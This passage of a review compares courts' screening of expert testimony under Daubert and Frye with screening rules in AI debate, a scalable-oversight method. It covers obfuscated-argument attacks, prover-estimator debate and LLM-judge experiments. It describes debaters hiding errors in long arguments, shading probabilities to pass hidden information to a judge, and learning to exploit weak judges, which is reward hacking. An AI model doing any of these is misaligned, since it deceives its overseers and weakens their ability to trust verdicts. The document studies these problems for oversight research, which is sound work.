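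Jurs and DeVito are right that a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, though Cheng and Yoon sometimes write as if it did. Jurs and DeVito are also right that the published removal rates can't be trusted until someone explains the discrepancies. Neither point shows that defendants avoid *Frye* courts. The present evidence doesn't establish that a state's adoption of *Daubert* affects removals, but a moderate effect remains possible.

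Both teams had only five switches to *Daubert* to study. The Institute for Legal Reform (2021), a business lobbying group, lists Maryland, Florida, New Jersey, Missouri and the District of Columbia as the latest to adopt the standard. Adding these five would double the number of switches, but business groups' interest in the issue makes it harder to argue that the timing was unrelated to politics.

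### The experts whom lawyers hired

Even if defendants don't change courts, a stricter rule might affect lawsuits by changing which experts lawyers choose. In *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, Helland and Klick (2009; journal publication 2012) used a large dataset of state court litigation to test whether the observable characteristics of experts retained in civil cases changed when a state adopted *Daubert*. They found very little evidence of an effect, including in a more detailed analysis of product liability cases, where critics of "junk science" had been most worried.

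RAND's study and the Federal Judicial Center's survey of lawyers both suggested that lawyers respond to strict screening by choosing experts more carefully. If state adoption of *Daubert* had the same effect, some sign of it should appear in the experts lawyers retained.

Several explanations could reconcile the findings. The lawyers in the survey worked in federal court, where *Daubert* had applied for years, and many of them probably used the same experts in state cases. Lawyers in *Frye* states may have become more careful at the same time, which would hide the change in any comparison between states. Alternatively, the formal switch to *Daubert* may have changed too little in the courtroom for lawyers to respond.

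Helland and Klick conclude that adopting *Daubert* has not made expert testimony in state courts more rigorous, which goes somewhat beyond what they measured. A toxicologist with the same observable characteristics as before may still write a more careful report, check her calculations or drop a claim she can't support. The study is good evidence that lawyers did not replace one recognizable kind of expert with another, but weaker evidence about the quality of the testimony.

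### The Zantac lawsuits

Courts can reach opposite results even under the same formal rule, as they did in two sets of lawsuits in which plaintiffs claimed that the heartburn drug Zantac had caused their cancers. In 2022 a federal court excluded the plaintiffs' experts. In 2024 a Delaware trial court admitted the plaintiffs' experts in the Delaware cases, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025.

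Delaware's courts also follow *Daubert*, so a study that sorts courts by their official test would put both trial courts in the same group. Their disagreement therefore can't come from the difference between *Daubert* and the Frye test. It more closely resembles the differences between individual judges that Sundararaman and Tyler found in patent cases. One drug is limited evidence, and plaintiffs in different courts can present different experts and newer research. But the reversal fits Cheng and Yoon's suggestion that appeals courts can do more than an evidence rule's wording to make the rule matter.

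Delaware also shows that removal rates can miss the effects of plaintiffs' choice of court. Federal law treats a company as a citizen of the state where it is incorporated, and many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Plaintiffs who sue such a company there can often prevent it from removing the case to federal court. If plaintiffs choose Delaware because they expect its judges to be more lenient, their choice affects who wins but doesn't change the number of removals.

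The lawsuits also show a weakness in most counts of exclusions. The Institute for Legal Reform notes that a single ruling on causation experts can decide whether thousands of claims go forward. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 rulings. Of these, 999 decide one claim each, and judges exclude the expert in 400 of those. The last ruling decides 10,000 claims.

| The last ruling | Exclusion rate | Share of claims that lose their expert |
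|---|---|---|
| Admits the expert | 40.0% | 3.6% |
| Excludes the expert | 40.1% | 94.6% |

Cooper's 2,127 motions and the consultancies' yearly counts give a ruling in a small contract dispute the same weight as one that decides a national drug litigation. A single ruling in a litigation that large could end nearly every claim in the sample but barely change the exclusion rate. A random sample of rulings will probably miss it altogether.

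Counting claims instead creates the opposite problem. If one judge excludes one group of experts and 10,000 claims fail, the count will show a very large shift towards defendants, although it reflects a single judgment about a single body of science. A researcher could report both figures and treat all claims that depend on one ruling as a single observation when testing for significance. That would leave few independent observations, because few drugs or chemicals produce litigation on that scale.

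## The theory of screening arguments in AI debate

In court, the burden of proof determines who loses when the proponent's evidence fails. Designers of an AI debate can choose how strictly to screen arguments and who wins when no argument passes. Most work on these choices so far is mathematical.

### Debate as first proposed

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win more often.

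The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, so they don't have to lay out everything relevant to the question. For example, if one recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other Bali, the first can object that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can reply that expedited service takes two weeks.

A judge can settle a debate about even a very large computation by checking one small part of it. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The debater must also state how many are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After about 20 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

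The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues proved that debate can in theory settle a very large class of problems, including many that the judge could never work through alone. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which half of a false argument is wrong.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

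In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played the debate game on physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number from cryptography with more than 600 digits. A fast test shows that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime.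 They had more trouble telling honest and dishonest arguments apart in the physics debates.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the two steps is false, and each is equally likely to be it. The debater can split both steps in the same way to get four, again with one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding the error.

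The judge can't dismiss every argument of this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and need every step. A dishonest opponent can claim that it contains an error without saying where. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument, and almost certainly in the dishonest one too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments small enough to search for an error, or robust enough to hold unless many steps fail.

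### What a screening rule does to accuracy

One possible remedy is a screening rule that gives debaters no credit for arguments nobody can check. It resembles Rule 702, which requires the proponent of expert testimony to show that it is reliable. Screening lets the judge reject an obfuscated argument without finding the error, but the judge will also reject honest arguments that are equally hard to check.

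Suppose, with invented numbers, that debaters assert 1,000 claims. Without screening, the judge accepts 90% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones; with screening, those rates fall to 60% and 5%. The effect of screening depends on how many of the claims are true.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Proponents' wins | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 true, no screening | 450 | 250 | 700 | 70% |
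| 500 true, screening | 300 | 25 | 325 | 77.5% |
| 800 true, no screening | 720 | 100 | 820 | 82% |
| 800 true, screening | 480 | 10 | 490 | 67% |

Screening reduces proponents' wins by more than 300 in both cases, but makes the verdicts more accurate in the first and less accurate in the second. With these acceptance rates, screening improves accuracy only if fewer than 60% of the claims are true.

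How often each side wins therefore does not measure how accurate the verdicts are. When 800 claims are true and there is no screening, proponents win 820 times, close to the 800 they should win. But 180 of the verdicts are wrong, because the judge accepts 100 false claims and rejects 80 true ones, and these errors nearly cancel out in the number of wins.

Counting correct verdicts also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With 800 true claims, screening stops the judge from accepting 90 false claims but makes the judge reject 240 more true ones. Screening would still be worthwhile if accepting a false claim did at least three times as much harm as rejecting a true one, which is plausible if the false claim is that a dangerous system is safe.

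In training, the share of true claims can also change. The more often true claims win compared with false ones, the more a debater gains by asserting them. In the example, screening widens that gap from 40 percentage points to 55. Debaters might then assert fewer false claims, much as lawyers may have stopped hiring experts whom judges would exclude. But debaters might also stop asserting true claims that are hard to check.

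### Who gains from the default outcome

In the example, one debater asserts a claim and the other doubts it. If claims are rejected by default, the doubter wins whenever the argument cannot be checked, even if the claim is true. The doubter is then like a defendant whose opponent has lost her only expert.

A rule that screens out uncheckable arguments gives the doubter an incentive to make everything look uncheckable. Irving and colleagues raised a related problem when they warned that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. A screening rule therefore needs a test for what counts as checkable whose result the doubter can't control.

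The default can also favor the side that asserts. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one of these protocols, in which the first debater goes through a computation step by step and the second can stop it to object. The judge then checks only the disputed step. If the second debater never objects, the first wins.

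This default is reasonable only if the doubter can find a bad step. The protocol makes that possible by requiring the first debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that such an argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

Third, each debater could defend a rival answer under the same screening rule. Suppose an argument for the right answer passes 60% of the time, an argument for the wrong answer passes 5% of the time, and the two results are independent. In 57% of debates, only the honest debater's argument passes, and in 2%, only the dishonest debater's does. In the other 41%, both pass or neither does. If the judge settles these by a coin toss, the honest debater wins 77.5% of all debates. With the unscreened rates of 90% and 50%,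 the honest debater would win 70%.

In this design, screening improves accuracy whatever share of the original claims is true, because the default favors neither side. If the judge instead left the ties undecided, only 59% of the questions would get a verdict, but about 97% of those verdicts would be right.

The calculation assumes that "the claim is true" and "the claim is false" are equally easy to support when they are right, which is often not the case. A debater can prove that a program has a bug by giving one input on which it fails, but proving that it has no bugs requires an argument that covers every input. In such cases, an even-handed rule will still favor one of the answers.

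Making the debaters swap roles doesn't solve this. Irving and colleagues suggest playing each debate twice, with the roles swapped, if the player who goes first turns out to have an advantage. Both debaters would then gain equally from the default, but a true claim that is hard to check would lose both times.

### How prover-estimator debate works

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) developed a protocol with two debaters. The prover answers a yes-or-no question and breaks the argument for its answer into parts. The estimator only has to judge how likely each part is to be true, and doesn't have to find the error in a flawed argument.

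1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
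5. After a fixed number of rounds, they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge directly.

In this version, the prover chooses which subclaim to pursue, as the doubter did in earlier versions, and has to show that the estimator's numbers are wrong. If neither of them can find an error, the estimator wins.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The prover first receives a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator considered the prover's answer likely. In each later round, the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim they came from. The prover gains the difference between this and the estimator's earlier probability for that claim if it correctly predicted the direction, and loses it otherwise. The stakes grow each round, and in the last round the human judge's verdict replaces the implied probability.

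The four-step argument from Barnes and Christiano's recipe shows why obfuscation no longer helps the prover. The estimator can detect that exactly one step is false but can't identify it, so it gives each step a 75% chance of being true. It also reports that the four can't all be true, which is consistent with its earlier estimate that the main claim is false. The prover picks a step and claims that 75% is too low. If the human judge finds the step true, which happens three times in four, the prover gains 0.25. If the step is false, the prover loses 0.75. The average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Claiming "too high" also averages zero, so the prover can expect to gain only if it knows where the error is.

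### The stability condition

An honest prover needs an argument that isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε* whenever the assumed answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, however the errors are related. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

One example is a claim that most studies show a drug to be effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, at least a quarter of those (one-sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true has a *ρ* of 100, because one false step in a random place overturns it, while each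 step has only a 1% chance of being the false one.

To see why the prover needs stability, suppose that *ρ* is 4, that the debaters split the question twice, and that the estimator dishonestly gives a true claim a probability of 50%. The initial reward is at most 1/64, and the prover loses half of that, or about 0.008, because of the estimator's answer. The error can shrink by a factor of at most 4 with each split, so to remain consistent, the estimator must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points about one of the subclaims, and by at least 3.1 points in the next round. The prover knows the right answers and follows the largest error each time, so it gains at least 0.031 when the human judge decides, which is more than it lost. In a 100-step argument, the estimator could make the error at each step so small that the prover would gain almost nothing.

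### What the proof guarantees

Let *d* be the number of times the debaters split a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim in it, earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator can hold its average payoff to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more.

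So if stable arguments are available, a prover that answers 70% of questions correctly can't expect to earn more than about 70% of what a fully honest one earns. The second result holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and obfuscated, so without stability the protocol may reject true claims but still doesn't reward false ones.

A judge could avoid rewarding false claims simply by rejecting everything, so the protocol's usefulness depends on the first result, which covers only stable arguments.

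The guarantees are also averages over many questions and don't ensure a correct result on each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but their procedure for constructing it requires the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. Because the estimator's strategy may depend on the prover's, they recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The amount of computation in the proof grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, which limits each split to a few subclaims. The way an earlier preprint defined stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

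### True claims without a qualifying argument

A prover can correctly identify a claim as true and still lose if every argument it can find is unstable, as with a long proof in which each step is essential or a conclusion that depends on a narrow majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters might support mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can verify, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

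A prover may also be unable to tell whether its own subclaims are true. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often know things from experience, while any argument a layperson could follow would be structured very differently. An AI system that has learned to recognize a disease from millions of scans may be right about a diagnosis without knowing whether each step of a textbook argument for it holds.

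Under Rule 702, one unreliable step can make an expert's testimony inadmissible, but a long chain of reliable steps can pass. The stability condition instead excludes long chains, even if every step is probably right, and admits a conclusion that rests on many imperfect studies if it would survive the failure of several. The condition is closer than Rule 702 to how David Michaels said scientists weigh evidence.

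Unlike a plaintiff, the prover can also choose to defend either yes or no. If only the right answer has a stable argument, an honest prover can win. If the right answer has no stable argument, the prover can't count on a reward for giving it. Its reward then falls below a known threshold, so the developers can at least tell that the training isn't working. They can treat the question as open, whereas a court has to rule for one side.

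### A protocol that screens arguments directly

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the screening explicit. The first debater breaks its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to *ρ*. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit set in advance, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debaters repeat the process until a person can judge what remains.

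This gives the rule a definite test for checkability that doesn't depend on the doubter's opinion. The second debater needs to understand how the subclaims combine but doesn't need to know which are false. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and the first debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting it must be misreported, so a random pick from the list has at least a 25% chance of finding one. If the first debater lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could reverse the result. The sensitivity is then 50, so with a limit of 4 the first debater loses even if all 50 papers are reported accurately.

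A false claim survives a single debate fairly often. With a limit of 4 and three rounds of splitting, the chance of catching it may be only 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. An honest debater with a qualifying argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject a claim, and about 190 debates would raise the chance of catching a false one to 95%. Raising the limit to 50 would admit the argument from 50 papers, but reaching the same 95% could then take about 375,000 debates. A higher limit therefore lets designers reject fewer true claims but can require many more debates.

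The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they apply to each question separately and make honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions and seeing the answers. Better rules therefore can't rescue fragile true claims with little effort unless they rely on a further assumption about how people judge. All of these results assume that the person's final answer is correct.

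### What an accepted argument can still convey

Even if a screening rule leads to the right verdict, the prover may have many acceptable ways to reach it. Holland and colleagues studied how a debater could use that freedom in the protocol where silence favors the asserting side. The debater's reported probabilities only have to be accurate to within a small tolerance, so it can shade each one slightly without losing. In their mathematical model, these small biases can reveal information about an unrelated question, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater with a hidden aim could therefore influence the judge's beliefs about other matters while winning honestly on the question it was asked.

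A partial remedy is to let the second debater check for a persistent bias over several rounds as well as for errors in single steps. This narrows the range of biases a debater can use undetected, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't stop every way of passing on hidden information.

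## Experiments on AI debate that bear on screening

The mathematical results assume that debaters play well and that the person who settles the last step gets it right. Experiments show how actual language models and people behave. No published experiment appears to vary how strictly a judge screens arguments and report how often the asserting and doubting sides win, but several are similar in some respects.

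### Debates with verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story defended rival answers for three rounds. The judge, either a person or another copy of the model, had not read the story. A simple program searched the story for the words of each quotation and labeled the quotation verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

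| What the judge had | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, assigned the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The adviser could also use the quotation tool, so the table shows the value of having an opponent, not the value of verification. To isolate the effect of verification, Khan and colleagues ran versions in which debaters could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, which made it easier for the dishonest debater to lie.

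The quotation-only version is the closest to a strict screening rule in these experiments. The judge always had to pick one of the two answers, so its accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate, and removing everything the program couldn't check raised that rate. But each debater argued for its own answer, and the judge had no default outcome, so the comparison can't show whether screening would favor a debater who only casts doubt on the other's answer.

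The questions were also unusually well suited to screening. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered answerable, so the story nearly always contained evidence for the right answer. Even so, their review of the 12% of debates that human judges got wrong found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of them, or about 3% of all debates. More often (67%), the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. On questions that depend more on inference, a rule that admitted only quotations could easily do more harm than good.

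The program checked only that the quoted words were in the story. A debater could still quote a real passage misleadingly, much as an expert can draw an unsupported conclusion from sound data. Model judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions. A jury never hears excluded testimony, but these judges had to read the unverified quotations and disregard them. A screening rule would probably work better if a program removed arguments that failed the check before the judge read them.

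### Judges who can decline to decide

Khan and colleagues' human judges also reported how confident they were. If researchers discard every verdict with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions get an answer, and 94% of those answers are right. Since overall accuracy was 88%, roughly three quarters of the discarded verdicts must also have been right. Discarding low-confidence verdicts makes the remaining ones more reliable but removes many correct ones, and the results for the other 35% of questions would depend on the default outcome.

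*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. The judge compares each challenge with the reply to it and rules that the challenge is valid, that the reply is valid, or that the point is unresolved. It also has an adjustable decision threshold, the kind of setting one would vary to test screening.

### When the debater chooses its side

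Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding, logic and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and it and three weaker models served as judges. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for an assigned answer. Debate also usually made them more accurate than answering alone when only the debaters could see a source text, but it helped little or not at all when the judge had the same information.

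Quotation verification may explain the better results in the tasks with a source text, since debaters could use it only there. Another possible explanation is that the judge in those tasks lacked the text, so almost any help would have been useful. Kenton and colleagues did not run the tasks without the quotation tool, so their results can't be used to separate the two explanations.

Their other comparison more closely resembles a burden of proof. They selected the debates in which one debater defended the answer the same model gave when asked directly. This debater represented a system that asserts what it believes, and its opponent represented a doubter. They compared the judge's verdicts in these debates with its verdicts when a lone adviser defended the same kind of answer.

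With an opponent present, the judge followed the asserting side less often. It was much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. On the tasks with a source text, where 88% of the asserted answers were right, the judge was more accurate overall with the lone adviser. There were so few wrong answers to catch that the added skepticism made the judge reject more additional right answers than wrong ones. The arithmetic of screening predicts this pattern, although here the skepticism came from an opponent and not from a rule.

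### Wins by side and accuracy

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format in which only one side has a claim to support. A proposer writes a program or solves a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. The researchers know the right verdict from hidden tests or a stored solution. They tried five combinations of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

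The table below shows the reported effect of the critic's opening verdict on the judge's acceptance of correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns are estimates that combine those effects with the proposer's usual success rate on the same tasks. All figures are percentage points.

| Proposer and judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's wins | Correct verdicts |
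|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | +1.8 | −35.0 | −8 | +11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | +12.3 | −20.5 | 0 | +15 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24 | +17 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | +0.9 | +4.5 | +2 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | +3.4 | −0.6 | +2 | +2 |

In the first three rows, accuracy rose by similar amounts, but the proposer won less often in one case, equally often in another and much more often in the third. These results differed because the judges had been making different errors. On its own, Opus 4.5 had rejected many correct answers, while the Qwen judge had accepted too many wrong ones. A researcher who saw only how often the proposer won might have concluded that the critic had three unrelated effects. Researchers who count court outcomes have the same limitation, since they see only which side won.

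The critic made little difference in the last two rows. In those combinations, it was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection without checking it.

### An accidental test of burden-of-proof instructions

Elasky and colleagues also came closer than anyone else to varying a standard of proof. They originally instructed the judge to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defense as biased, to mark an answer wrong only if it failed on a concrete input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The last two instructions put the burden of proof on whoever doubts the answer, the reverse of Rule 702, which puts it on the party offering the expert testimony.

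The researchers then removed all four instructions and measured the results with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. The 35B Qwen judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 when it heard only the proposer, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 when it also heard a critic. The gpt-oss judge's score in debates fell from 0.79 to 0.73, partly because some verdicts were in an unreadable format.

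This is weak evidence about screening because the four instructions changed together and some worked against others. The score also doesn't show whether the proposer won more or less often. Before the change, though, the judge sometimes invented a failing input, made an arithmetic error while tracing it, and rejected an answer that both debaters considered correct. This suggests that requiring concrete evidence doesn't help much if the judge can make it up.

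The check can also be faulty. In earlier debates on a popular set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions, and their review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In some cases, both debaters had written code that met the description, but a faulty test rejected it.

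The judge's instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) forbid placing a higher burden of proof on one side. A simple first test would compare that instruction with one that assigns the burden to the proponent.

### Debates without an evidence check

Khan and colleagues expected debate to fail without verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could invent a consistent story that the judge could not disprove. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates without a verification tool on little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and 507 people served as judges across five experiments.

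In the main experiment with single judges, accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. The low starting point was partly deliberate, as about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. A lone adviser produced no improvement. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. So debate can help without an evidence check, at least for people, but 58% is far below the 88% in the experiment with stories. The tasks, debaters and judges all differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of that check.

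*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they already believed, which is a rough proxy for honesty. But in direct comparisons, the arguments they made against their own beliefs received higher ratings for quality, especially clarity and relevance. A judge who screens arguments by how sound they seem, without an evidence check, could therefore exclude more honest arguments than dishonest ones.

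### What happens when debaters train

All the experiments described so far used models that hadn't been trained under the debate's rules, so they can't show the kind of adaptation that may have followed *Daubert*. Carro and colleagues summarize the few studies that did train debaters. In one from 2026, training against a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. It leaves the problem of making judges harder to exploit to future work. A screening rule might help, though debaters could learn to exploit that too.

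### The experiment that the court studies suggest

Programming tasks would be good for trying out a screening rule, because researchers can establish the truth independently once they have corrected the tests. One debater would claim either that a program works or that it has a bug, and the other would dispute it. Half of the claims would be true, and some of these should be hard to support with a checkable argument.

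In the first stage, the researchers would collect the arguments once and assign the rule at random. Depending on the rule, a program would pass everything to the judge, remove factual statements it couldn't reproduce, or remove any argument with an uncheckable step. The researchers would also vary whether the claim fails, stands or remains open when nothing survives. The judge would see the same debates under every combination, so there would be no selection effect. This comparison has never been possible in court, because each lawsuit gets one ruling under one rule.

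The researchers should record every argument a debater offers, whether or not the opponent challenges it, and any drafts the debater abandons. They could then report exclusions as a share of all arguments and as a share of challenged ones. For each default outcome, they would count how often the asserting side and the doubting side win, separately for true and false claims.

In the second stage, separate groups of debaters would train under each rule and could decline to assert a claim. Suppose the strict rule excludes 40% of the arguments from debaters who trained without it, but only 15% from debaters who trained with it. Because the rule is fixed, the fall must come from the debaters, whereas in court data it might mean that judges had become lenient. The researchers could check whether the debaters had found better arguments, stopped making false claims, or given up on true claims that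 were hard to support. They would need to score the debates against the truth rather than the judge's verdicts, in case the debaters had learned to exploit the judge.

The first stage would take fairly little compute. With independent debates, about 1,600 under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points in a win rate near 50%, and reusing the same debates should reduce that number. By comparison, Kenton and colleagues generated about 5 million model responses for their study. The second stage would take much more compute, because the researchers would have to repeat the training several times under each rule. Debaters from one training run share the habits they learned, so even ten thousand debates between them would show only one instance of adaptation.
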